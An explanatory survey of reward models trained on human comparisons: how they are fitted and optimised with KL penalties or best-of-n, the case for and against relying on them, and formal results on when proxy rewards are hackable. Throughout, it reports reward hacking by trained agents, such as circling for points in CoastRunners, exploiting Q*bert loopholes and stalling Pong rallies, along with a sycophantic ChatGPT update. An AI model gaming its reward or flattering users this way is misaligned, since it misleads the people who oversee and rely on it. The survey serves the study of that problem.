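# Reward Models Learned from Human Preferences: Why They Are Used and When They Are Safe to Optimise

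## How a reward model is learned from comparisons and used in training

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's behaviour by how much people are likely to prefer it. Developers fit the network to a limited number of human judgements, then train a second system, such as a chatbot, to earn high scores from the network instead of from people. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this procedure as a central framework for aligning large language models with human preferences. It helps only as long as higher scores go with behaviour that people want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) therefore asked, "When is it safe to optimise a proxy?"

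Researchers have taken roughly three positions on whether to optimise learned rewards. Some would do so with care. Others would use learned rewards only to train a system in a controlled setting, and would validate that system before anyone relies on it. The most cautious would avoid them. The disagreement depends on details of how a reward model produces its scores and how training uses them.

### Proxy rewards and the true reward

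The system in training is the policy: a rule that gives a probability to each action or answer in each situation. The true reward is what people actually want from the policy, which they can observe only in part. A proxy reward is any score that developers optimise in place of the true reward. Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward or leave it unimproved. (Skalse and colleagues also have a strict formal notion, under which a proxy and a true reward are hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite order.)

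A learned reward model is one kind of proxy. An older kind is the hand-written reward, a formula over quantities a computer can measure directly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the game's score as its reward, on the assumption that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% higher than human players without having to finish the course.

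A verifiable reward comes from a check with a definite result, such as whether a program passes its unit tests or whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one. The check does not predict anyone's preferences, but it is still a proxy, since bad code can pass its tests. It also requires a task for which somebody can write the check. Nobody has a unit test for whether a summary is faithful or a letter of condolence is tactful, so developers use reward models for such tasks. A reward model infers its criteria from examples of human choices. Because these criteria are not written down, a developer cannot read through them to look for loopholes.

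### From a human choice to a score

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to modern neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and chose the better clip in each pair. One network learned to predict their choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns more reward, then trained the agent on those predictions. Such an agent may need thousands of hours of practice, far more than people could practically score by hand, but the predictor allowed them to give feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. People could also teach behaviour that they could recognise but not demonstrate.

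The version for language models adds a stage at the start. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which later work has largely followed. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers to prompts, and the team trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them on a set of about 13,000 prompts. This imitation-trained model served as the reference policy, the model before any reward training. The team then sampled between four and nine answers to each prompt in a second set of about 33,000, and labellers ranked them, giving between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. To make the reward model, the team took a copy of the imitation-trained model, removed the final layer, which produces words, and had the network output a single number instead.

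What remains is to turn choices into numbers. Take one prompt, two answers A and B, and a labeller who picks one. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a person picks A depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(A preferred) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

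The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that people choose A 50% of the time. This rises to 73% if A scores one point higher than B, and to 95% if A scores three points higher.

Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

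and the training algorithm adjusts the network to lower its average over the whole dataset. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picks A, as predicted, and 1.31 if the labeller picks B. Each comparison also pushes the two scores apart or together, with a force equal to the probability that the model had given to the other outcome: 0.27 after the expected choice and 0.73 after the surprising one. If people in fact choose A 73 times in 100, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at 1.

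The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so comparisons determine these differences but not the scores themselves. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as scores of 2 and 1. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted all scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes no predicted choices, even if the constant differs between prompts. So a score measures only how an answer compares with other answers to the same prompt, not whether it is good.

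The gap between two answers' scores is the log odds that people pick one over the other. It measures how reliably people make that choice, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. For example, a clumsy layout that every labeller notices can produce a larger gap than a dangerous factual error that most of them miss.

### What the comparisons measure

People often disagree about which response is better. In the InstructGPT project, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and a separate group whose judgements the team did not use for training agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50%. As a rough estimate, if every comparison were equally hard and labellers chose independently, 72.6% agreement would mean that each labeller sided with the majority about 84% of the time, and no reward model could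 predict individual labels more often than that. The project's reward models predicted the choices of labellers in the training group 72.4% of the time and those of labellers outside it 69.6% of the time.

Even careful labellers disagree about which output is better. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained their labellers closely and monitored them throughout. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on a subset of the comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier project of the same kind, reports significant disagreement even between labellers who understood the task alike and were trying to be consistent, especially when the two outputs were similar.

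The Bradley-Terry model tolerates some inconsistency in labellers' choices because it treats those choices as probabilistic. It handles accidental errors less well, since it assumes they become rarer as the gap in reward grows, but a tired person can press the wrong button on even the easiest pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability from ever passing 95%. Neither the model nor this adjustment deals with errors that labellers share. If most of them prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, more data will only make the reward model reproduce that preference more accurately.

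Labels also do not always record what the developers want. During training, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user, even where a request might be harmful. For the final evaluations, they asked labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness, because that was what the team really cared about. They acknowledged this difference and left the harder design decisions to later work. The reward model therefore learned a ranking of answers that the team knew differed in places from its own, which shows that a proxy can differ from the true reward before any policy has trained against it.

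### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Developers most often use the reward model for reinforcement learning. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this loop on about 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update.

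Developers rarely maximise the score alone. They subtract a penalty for drifting from the reference policy:

maximise: average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy in training and π_ref the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers that π gives. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The constant β sets how strongly training penalises divergence from π_ref.

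According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer and keeps its answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on. The second effect matters more for safety. A policy that changes during training will produce behaviour outside the range the reward model learned from, where the scores may be wrong. This is called distribution shift. Fresh comparisons on the new behaviour can help, and Christiano and colleagues collected theirs while the agent trained. In the InstructGPT project, most comparisons used answers from the imitation-trained models, and some used answers from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. When an imperfect score is optimised too far, more proxy reward can bring less true reward. This is called overoptimisation, and Ouyang and colleagues added their penalty to limit it.

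The penalised objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. With the definition of KL written out, the objective for a given prompt equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is at its best when the policy equals π*. In words, the ideal policy takes the reference policy's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales. Real training only approximates this, but the formula shows where the optimisation is heading.

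The effect of a one-point score gap on the new policy depends on β. If the reference policy gives answers A and B, which score 2 and 1, half the time each, the new policy gives A 52% of the time with β = 10 and 73% of the time with β = 1. With β = 0.1, the odds in favour of A are about 22,000 to 1.

Under this formula, an answer that the reference policy never gives stays at zero probability, but the penalty does not stop a very rare answer from becoming common if its score is high enough. Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer a million times as often as a strange one. At β = 0.1, the strange answer becomes equally likely if its score is about 1.4 points higher, since 0.1 × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 1.4. If the reward model added those 1.4 points by mistake, the exact solution still gives the strange answer as often as the ordinary one.

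Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, as r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, so developers can fit the policy directly to human choices, without a separate reward network or reinforcement learning. This method is called direct preference optimisation, and the policy it trains still contains an implicit reward model fitted to the same kind of data.

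### Best-of-n sampling

A reward model can also be used without changing the policy's parameters. In best-of-n sampling, the reference policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees the highest-scoring answer. This requires computing n answers for every prompt, whereas reinforcement learning needs most of its computation during training.

Best-of-n still amounts to a new policy, since it makes high-scoring answers more common, and its distance from the reference policy has a simple formula:

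KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

We can see why by replacing each answer with its rank u, between 0 and 1, among everything the reference policy might write. A random answer's rank is uniformly distributed, while the rank of the best of n answers has density n·u^(n−1). The average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.84 nats for n = 16.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the n samples are unlikely to contain the same answer twice, as with long texts, but far too high when few answers are possible. For a model that answers only yes or no, with equal probability, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is.

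In best-of-n sampling, drift grows slowly with n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, went as far as n = 60,000 and reached a KL of only about 10 nats. They found that in reinforcement learning without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps and is far larger for a comparable change in reward. They therefore warn against using KL to compare how hard the two methods have optimised.

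Best-of-n also has a limit that the KL penalty lacks. It can make any single answer at most n times as likely as before, because the answer must first appear among the n samples. With n = 16, a one-in-a-million answer reaches the user at most 16 times in a million, whatever its score. This protects against rare answers that the reward model greatly overrates, but it does little against errors in scoring ordinary answers. If the reward model overrates length, for example, the 16 samples will usually include a long answer, and best-of-n will tend to select it.

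## The case for learning a reward and optimising it

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, set out the case for optimising learned rewards as a research programme for building agents that behave as their users intend. Games supply a score, but most useful work does not, and users often know what they want only implicitly. They hoped for a method that allows surprising good solutions, such as AlphaGo's move 37 in the board game Go, which no human would have recommended, but excludes surprising bad ones, such as exploiting a bug in a simulator. An agent that merely copied people would produce neither kind of solution.

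Learning a reward and then optimising it separates what an agent should achieve from how it achieves it. The reward model learns the goal, and reinforcement learning finds a way to reach it. The user can judge results without having to work out which earlier action caused them. Developers can switch to a better learning algorithm when one appears. They can also test the reward model on its own, by comparing its scores with new human judgements, before checking how well the policy optimises those scores.

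The programme assumes that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. In support of the first assumption, Leike and colleagues point out that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning has handled other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, given enough labelled data. If both assumptions hold, the reward model could address many related safety problems at once. Users do not want an agent to disable its monitoring, resist being switched off or cause needless damage, so they could teach the reward model to give all of these behaviours low scores.

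A short argument shows that a suitable reward function exists. Take the set of all histories of acceptable behaviour, and reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far is in that set. If the set is not empty, an agent that maximises this reward perfectly will behave acceptably. But the argument does not establish whether a network can represent such a function, learn it from an affordable number of labels and apply it correctly to new cases. These are all open problems.

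They also aimed only for enough trust to say that new systems are more aligned than current ones, without making the work so burdensome that anyone has a reason to skip it. They stated that success was not guaranteed. Ouyang and colleagues defend their work on InstructGPT similarly, arguing that improving today's systems quickly shows what works and what doesn't. They concede that this does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

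### Judging is easier than demonstrating or specifying

The best-known evidence for this claim comes from Christiano and colleagues, who taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to perform a series of backflips and land upright each time, using 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. It is unclear how to write a reward formula for a backflip, and few people could demonstrate one by controlling the robot's joints, but anyone can see which of two clips looks more like one. The team also used 800 comparisons to teach another simulated robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an agent in the driving game Enduro to keep level with other cars. The researchers gave the feedback for these behaviours themselves and judged success by watching, since no score existed.

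The benchmark tasks are a stricter test because each has a true score that the team could hide from the agent and later use to evaluate it. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons brought the agents close to the results of ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons did better than one trained by a comparable algorithm on the game's own score, because labellers rewarded any progress towards passing other cars and the score did not. How easily people can judge behaviour depends on what they see. In Q\*bert, the agent never cleared the first level, perhaps because clips of one or two seconds from that game are confusing.

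The labour was cheap because contractors took only three to five seconds on an average comparison. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. They chose comparisons over numerical ratings because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that, for language models, comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have a single correct example to imitate.

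Leike and colleagues also appeal to complexity theory. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, while checking a proposed trip is quick. Most computer scientists believe this gap is real for a large class of problems. But the analogy supports verifiable rewards better than it supports reward models, because a person may judge quickly and still be wrong.

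For tasks that people cannot judge unaided, Leike and colleagues propose *recursive reward modelling*. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, reading every draft would take too long, so the user first trains assistants on narrower jobs, such as summarising the plot or checking the grammar, and then uses their reports to judge the agent that writes the novel. That agent might in turn help the user evaluate something harder. The argument resembles a proof by induction, in which each aligned generation helps the user judge the next one well enough to align it too. It fails if small errors by the assistants grow into larger errors in the agents they help to train, and Leike and colleagues leave open whether they would. The user must also have every aspect of the result checked, since the new agent may optimise a neglected aspect in any direction.

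### Going past the demonstrator

A policy trained to imitate people can match them, and may do slightly better by being faster and more consistent, but imitation doesn't train it to improve beyond that. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to overcome this limit by inferring the demonstrator's goal from the demonstrations. It usually looks for a reward function under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, so it treats the demonstrator's mistakes as intended. Demonstrations alone are also consistent with many very different reward functions, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal.

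Rankings add the missing information, because the differences between a poor attempt and a slightly better one indicate the direction of improvement. A reward model may be able to extrapolate in that direction beyond the best attempt. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, tested this with a method called T-REX. For each of eight Atari games, they recorded 12 full episodes by partly trained agents and ranked them by the game's true score. They then trained a reward network on pairs of clips from these episodes, with the on-screen score and number of lives masked, using the same kind of loss as for human comparisons. They trained a new agent on the network's predictions for 50 million frames, with no further feedback.

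Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for anyone to rank the attempts. Their method, D-REX, first trains a policy to copy unranked demonstrations. It then makes the copy worse on purpose, by replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones, and ranks the resulting episodes by how little noise they contain. From there it proceeds like T-REX. The two projects used different demonstrations, so each learned policy needs comparing with its own best demonstration:

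| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 2,216 | 7,220.0 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 59 | 94.7 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 134 | 247.9 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 850 | 22,543.8 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 720 | 801.0 |
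| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 930 | 1,122.5 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games. D-REX did so in six of seven games and in both of its simulated robotics tasks. These results slightly overstate how well the methods perform, because each score is the best average from three training runs. T-REX also learned from perfect rankings. Probably the fairest single result for judging what human comparisons can do comes from a test in which Brown and colleagues replaced these rankings with the majority choices of paid online workers. Those choices were right for only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games.

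In Q\*bert, the D-REX agent exploited a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. The T-REX agent found a repeatable way of scoring by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed, and its reward model predicted true scores in this game poorly. Both agents succeeded if the true reward is the game's score, but if it is playing the game as its designers intended, they look more like the boat that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners. Without Q\*bert, D-REX's average gain over the best demonstration in Atari was 39%.

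The D-REX project also includes a theorem on when a learned reward is sure to carry a policy past its demonstrator. Write the true reward in each state as the learned reward plus an error no larger than e, and let future rewards count for less by a factor γ per step. If the learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1, the new policy beats the demonstrator whenever

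demonstrator's shortfall > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

The shortfall is the gap in true reward between the demonstrator and the best possible policy. The term d is the largest difference, across all features, between what the new policy and the best policy accumulate. This difference can lower the new policy's reward relative to the best policy's by at most d. Over a whole run, the errors can raise the apparent value of the new policy by at most e / (1 − γ) and lower that of the best policy by at most the same amount, which gives the factor of 2. With γ = 0.99, even an error of 0.01 per step requires a shortfall of more than 2 units of total reward.

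So a learned reward helps most when the demonstrator is poor and the reward model is good. The theorem is hard to apply because e is the largest error in *any* state, including states that no demonstration reached, and nobody can measure it without knowing the true reward. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) makes related criticisms of both methods: a policy trained on a fixed learned reward can reach states absent from the demonstrations, and D-REX's assumption that adding noise makes performance steadily worse may fail in more complex domains. That paper proposes a rival method, but its criticisms seem right. The evidence that reward models extrapolate well comes largely from tasks like Atari games, which have few controls and a clear notion of progress.

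### From a small set of labels to many outputs

The main evidence for language models is InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models were the larger size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85 ± 3% of the time, or 71 ± 4% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. A reward model trained on rankings for about 33,000 prompts apparently changed behaviour across a very wide range of requests.

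These comparisons overstate the reward model's contribution, because InstructGPT had also learned from example answers and GPT-3 had not. A better comparison is with the 175-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate those answers. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to that model 73.4 ± 2% of the time, so training on the learned reward added a good deal beyond imitation.

The improvement did not seem to depend on pleasing one small group of labellers, since people who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. The model could also follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although more than 96% of the training data was in English and very little of it concerned code. The evidence for these abilities is weaker because it comes from prompts the researchers picked as illustrations, not from systematic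 measurement.

InstructGPT improved less consistently on measures other than preference. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, its models made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. They produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but no fewer without that request, and many more when asked to be toxic. They showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the larger models improved, but the 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Labellers still preferred this small model's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so people can like a model's answers much better without the model having become more truthful.

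Training the largest model to optimise the learned reward took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, investing in alignment was more cost-effective than building larger models. But the training also reduced performance on several public language benchmarks, an effect they call an alignment tax. They recovered most of the loss, without making the answers less popular, by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. A stronger KL penalty worked less well, because it reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored the lost performance.

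### Why supporters think reward hacking is manageable

Supporters of learned rewards acknowledge that policies exploit them. Leike and colleagues call this "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". They separate reward gaming, in which an agent exploits errors in the reward function, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the feedback, code or memory that produces the reward. A better reward model would in principle solve gaming, while preventing tampering requires secure software. They were optimistic about handling gaming in practice because agents had trained on learned rewards without ruinous exploitation, though in only a few settings: simple grid worlds, Atari games and simulated motor control.

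The same paper reproduces less encouraging results from Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues in 2018. In one experiment, a new agent trained against a frozen reward model, and its predicted reward kept rising while its game score collapsed. The same method also produced learned rewards that followed the true score closely in Beam Rider, Hero and Q\*bert but poorly in Breakout, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge.

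Leike and colleagues take this as a reason for precautions. Developers can keep collecting feedback while the agent trains, so that people can correct loopholes as the agent finds them. They can also ask users about hypothetical outcomes, block some actions instead of penalising them, and search for inputs that fool the reward model and add them to its training data. An agent could defer to a person when the reward model is uncertain. In 2018 these were mostly proposals for research, and Leike and colleagues presented them that way.

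T-REX and D-REX used none of this continuing supervision, and true scores still rose in most games, so a frozen reward model does not always lead to failure. The danger is clearer in Pong. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies. The T-REX reward model for Pong likewise gave higher rewards to long games with no clear winner. D-REX lost badly at Pong and did worse than an agent that simply received one point for every step of play. It seems that a reward model trained on limited play can easily reward a rally just for being long.

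InstructGPT has a milder flaw of this kind. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility. Labellers may then have favoured answers that hedge, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. They thought that labels on deliberately difficult prompts could greatly reduce the problem. The error was visible, did little harm and had a plausible remedy, which is roughly what supporters mean by manageable.

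This argument relies on past cases, and in most of them failure was easy to notice. A game has a score that researchers can look up, and anybody can see that the pumpkin would burst. These cases are much weaker evidence about errors that look like good work to the people giving the feedback. Skalse and colleagues prove when increasing a proxy reward can reduce the true reward, but supporters are making a claim about how often this happens in training, which the formal results do not settle.

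### What developers have disclosed about current practice

Reward training no longer has to use a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Liu and colleagues still describe that approach as standard in 2026, but they also review verifiable rewards, direct preference optimisation and training on judgements from a language model instead of people.

Developers can also combine several sources of reward. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT too eager to please, describes how the company trained GPT-4o. The model first learned to imitate ideal answers written by people or existing models, and was then trained by reinforcement learning on a weighted set of reward signals. In choosing the signals, OpenAI considered whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules for model behaviour, and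 popular with users. The company said that each signal "has its quirks" and that it was always trying out new ones.

One signal in the withdrawn update was based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. During training a policy writes new answers that no user has rated, so this signal presumably came from a learned reward model that predicts ratings. That model would have been trained on single ratings by users instead of comparisons by paid labellers. OpenAI does not say how it computed the other signals or how much weight each had. It also does not identify the "primary reward signal" that it says had been limiting flattery. That signal could have been a preference reward model, a language model applying written criteria, or a mixture. The post describes a model from the spring of 2025, and OpenAI may train its newer models differently.

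It is therefore well documented that a leading laboratory was optimising signals based on human approval in a very widely used product, but it is not well documented how much of the training depended on them. The tasks customers request give some indication of how far exact checks could replace such signals. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers sort customers' prompts. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were classification or question-answering tasks, which are easier to mark automatically. The mix may have changed a good deal since then, but open-ended writing still has no exact check.

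## The case for using learned rewards only to train a policy before deployment

Supporters of learned rewards argue mostly from experience, since many policies have trained on them without ruinous exploitation. Skalse and colleagues concluded that developers can guarantee very little in advance, and recommended training a policy on a learned reward in a safe and controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. On this view, developers should treat the reward model as an aid to training and not as a specification of what people want.

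### Hackable pairs

The value of a policy, J(π), is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards usually counting for less. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no two policies meet both conditions, the pair of rewards is unhackable, meaning that increasing the proxy reward never reduces the true reward.

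The definition ignores how a training algorithm might get from π to π′. Skalse and colleagues made this choice because nobody can reliably predict what deep reinforcement learning will find. Algorithms often settle on policies well short of the best available, so better optimisation can suddenly produce new behaviour. They give the example of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. A guarantee that covers every pair of policies would hold whichever policies training found.

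Some unhackable pairs are uninteresting. Two rewards are *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order, so an equivalent proxy is as good as the true reward. A *trivial* reward gives every policy the same value, so it cannot be used to train a policy. A useful proxy would be simpler than the true reward, but not trivial, and still safe. The natural candidate is a *simplification*, which treats as equal some policies that the true reward ranks differently, keeps all existing ties, and never reverses a ranking.

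### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The robot's total reward is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans.

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Rankings that conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone: proxy 1, true 1. Bedroom and kitchen: proxy 0, true 2 |
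| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom: proxy 2, true 2.5. Kitchen alone: proxy 1, true 3 |

In the first two rows the designer simplifies by leaving rooms out, and in the last two by ignoring how much rooms differ in importance. Both methods are sometimes safe, but a small change in the numbers makes them unsafe. Roughly, the designer can safely overlook details that together matter less than any single detail the proxy includes. The exact condition is that the proxy and the true reward never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders, and Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule that replaces checking the sets. The number of sets grows from eight with three rooms to more than a million with 20. The designer would also need to know the true reward to check them.

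The safe verdicts in the table are based on the assumption that the robot does not randomise its choices. If it can, the proxy in the first row is no longer safe. A robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 2. If it instead cleans the attic and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the bedroom, it averages 1.5 on both. The proxy reward rises while the true reward falls, so the pair is hackable. The proxy in the third row fails in a similar way. This matters for AI systems because policies, including language models, usually randomise their choices during training.

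### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Theorem 1 generalises this result to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, meaning that it includes some policy and every other policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. On such a set, two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable only if they are equivalent. The theorem holds however the environment works, as long as the number of states and actions is finite.

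A proxy reward can rank individual actions correctly but still misrank policies that choose among them at random. Suppose there are three actions, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3. Always taking the second action gives 1 on both rewards. Taking the third action 40% of the time and the first action 60% of the time gives an average true reward of 0.8 and an average proxy reward of 1.2. The proxy therefore ranks this mixture above always taking the second action, even though the mixture is worse.

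More generally, a policy that takes the third action with probability q, and otherwise the first, earns a true reward of 2q and a proxy reward of 3q. When q is between 1/3 and 1/2, this policy has a higher proxy reward than the second action but a lower true reward. The conflict disappears only if the proxy reward for the third action is exactly 2. In this one-step case, two rewards rank all mixtures of actions the same way only when one is the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. A proxy must therefore preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between the actions' true rewards, as well as their order.

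This requirement is especially hard for reward models to meet, because the gap between two Bradley-Terry scores reflects how reliably people choose one response over the other, not how much the difference matters. Even a reward model that predicted every choice probability perfectly would probably form a hackable pair with the true reward.

For tasks with many steps, the proof uses *visit counts*, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. A policy's value is its visit counts multiplied by the corresponding rewards and added up:

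J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F_π(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and F_π(s, a) is the visit count. Each policy is a point in a space of visit counts. Because the formula is linear, all points with the same true reward lie on a flat surface, and so do all points with the same proxy reward. If the two surfaces through a policy are different, they cross, and some points on one side of the crossing have more proxy reward and less true reward. Any open set containing the policy includes some of these points. The two surfaces must therefore coincide if the rewards are unhackable, and because the surfaces are flat, the two rewards have the same ties everywhere. Since the rewards are unhackable, they must then rank all policies in the same order.

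We might hope to escape by considering only good policies, or only policies that rarely act at random. In the example with three actions, compare two policies that both take the third action at least 90% of the time:

- With the third action 90% of the time and the second 10%, the proxy reward is 2.8 and the true reward is 1.9.
- With the third action 94% of the time and the first 6%, the proxy reward is 2.82 and the true reward is 1.88.

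Both policies are within 0.2 of the highest possible proxy reward, and the rankings still conflict. Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. However narrowly we define near-optimal or near-deterministic policies, the set of them contains an open set, so Theorem 1 applies. Skalse's later summary of the paper, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, adds that the same is true of policies sufficiently close to a given base policy. A KL penalty therefore does not make the pair of reward functions unhackable, although it may reduce the damage.

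Theorem 1 does not strictly cover most neural networks. A network usually has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of situation and action, so the set of policies it can represent contains no open subset of the space of all policies. Skalse and colleagues give one example of an infinite policy set without open subsets that allows a simplification and one that does not, and leave the general case unsolved.

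This gap probably offers little reassurance. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper mainly about learned models of environments, proves Theorem 1 differently. One step in its proof is that two rewards conflict if some small change to a policy raises one and lowers the other. The same reasoning works for small changes to a network's parameters. The proxy and the true reward would avoid this conflict only if the directions that most increase each of them matched exactly at every setting of perhaps billions of parameters.

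### Finite sets of policies

The result changes if only finitely many policies are possible, as when policies must be deterministic and there are finitely many states and actions. By Theorem 2, any true reward then has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. If the policy in the three-action example may not mix actions, the proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3 are equivalent to the true rewards. A cruder proxy of 0, 0 and 2 is a simplification, because it ignores the difference between the first two actions but does not reverse the order of any pair.

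To prove the theorem, Skalse and colleagues gradually change the true reward into its negative, which reverses the ranking of every pair of policies. Before the first pair switches order, its two policies must tie. Stopping there gives a proxy that treats some policies as equal when the true reward does not, but reverses no pair. The proof also has to show that the change can be made without all the policies ever tying at once.

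*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a small error in Theorem 2, which also requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. The theorem fails for two policies, for example, because a proxy can only rank them correctly, reverse their order or treat them as equal. The main conclusion still holds.

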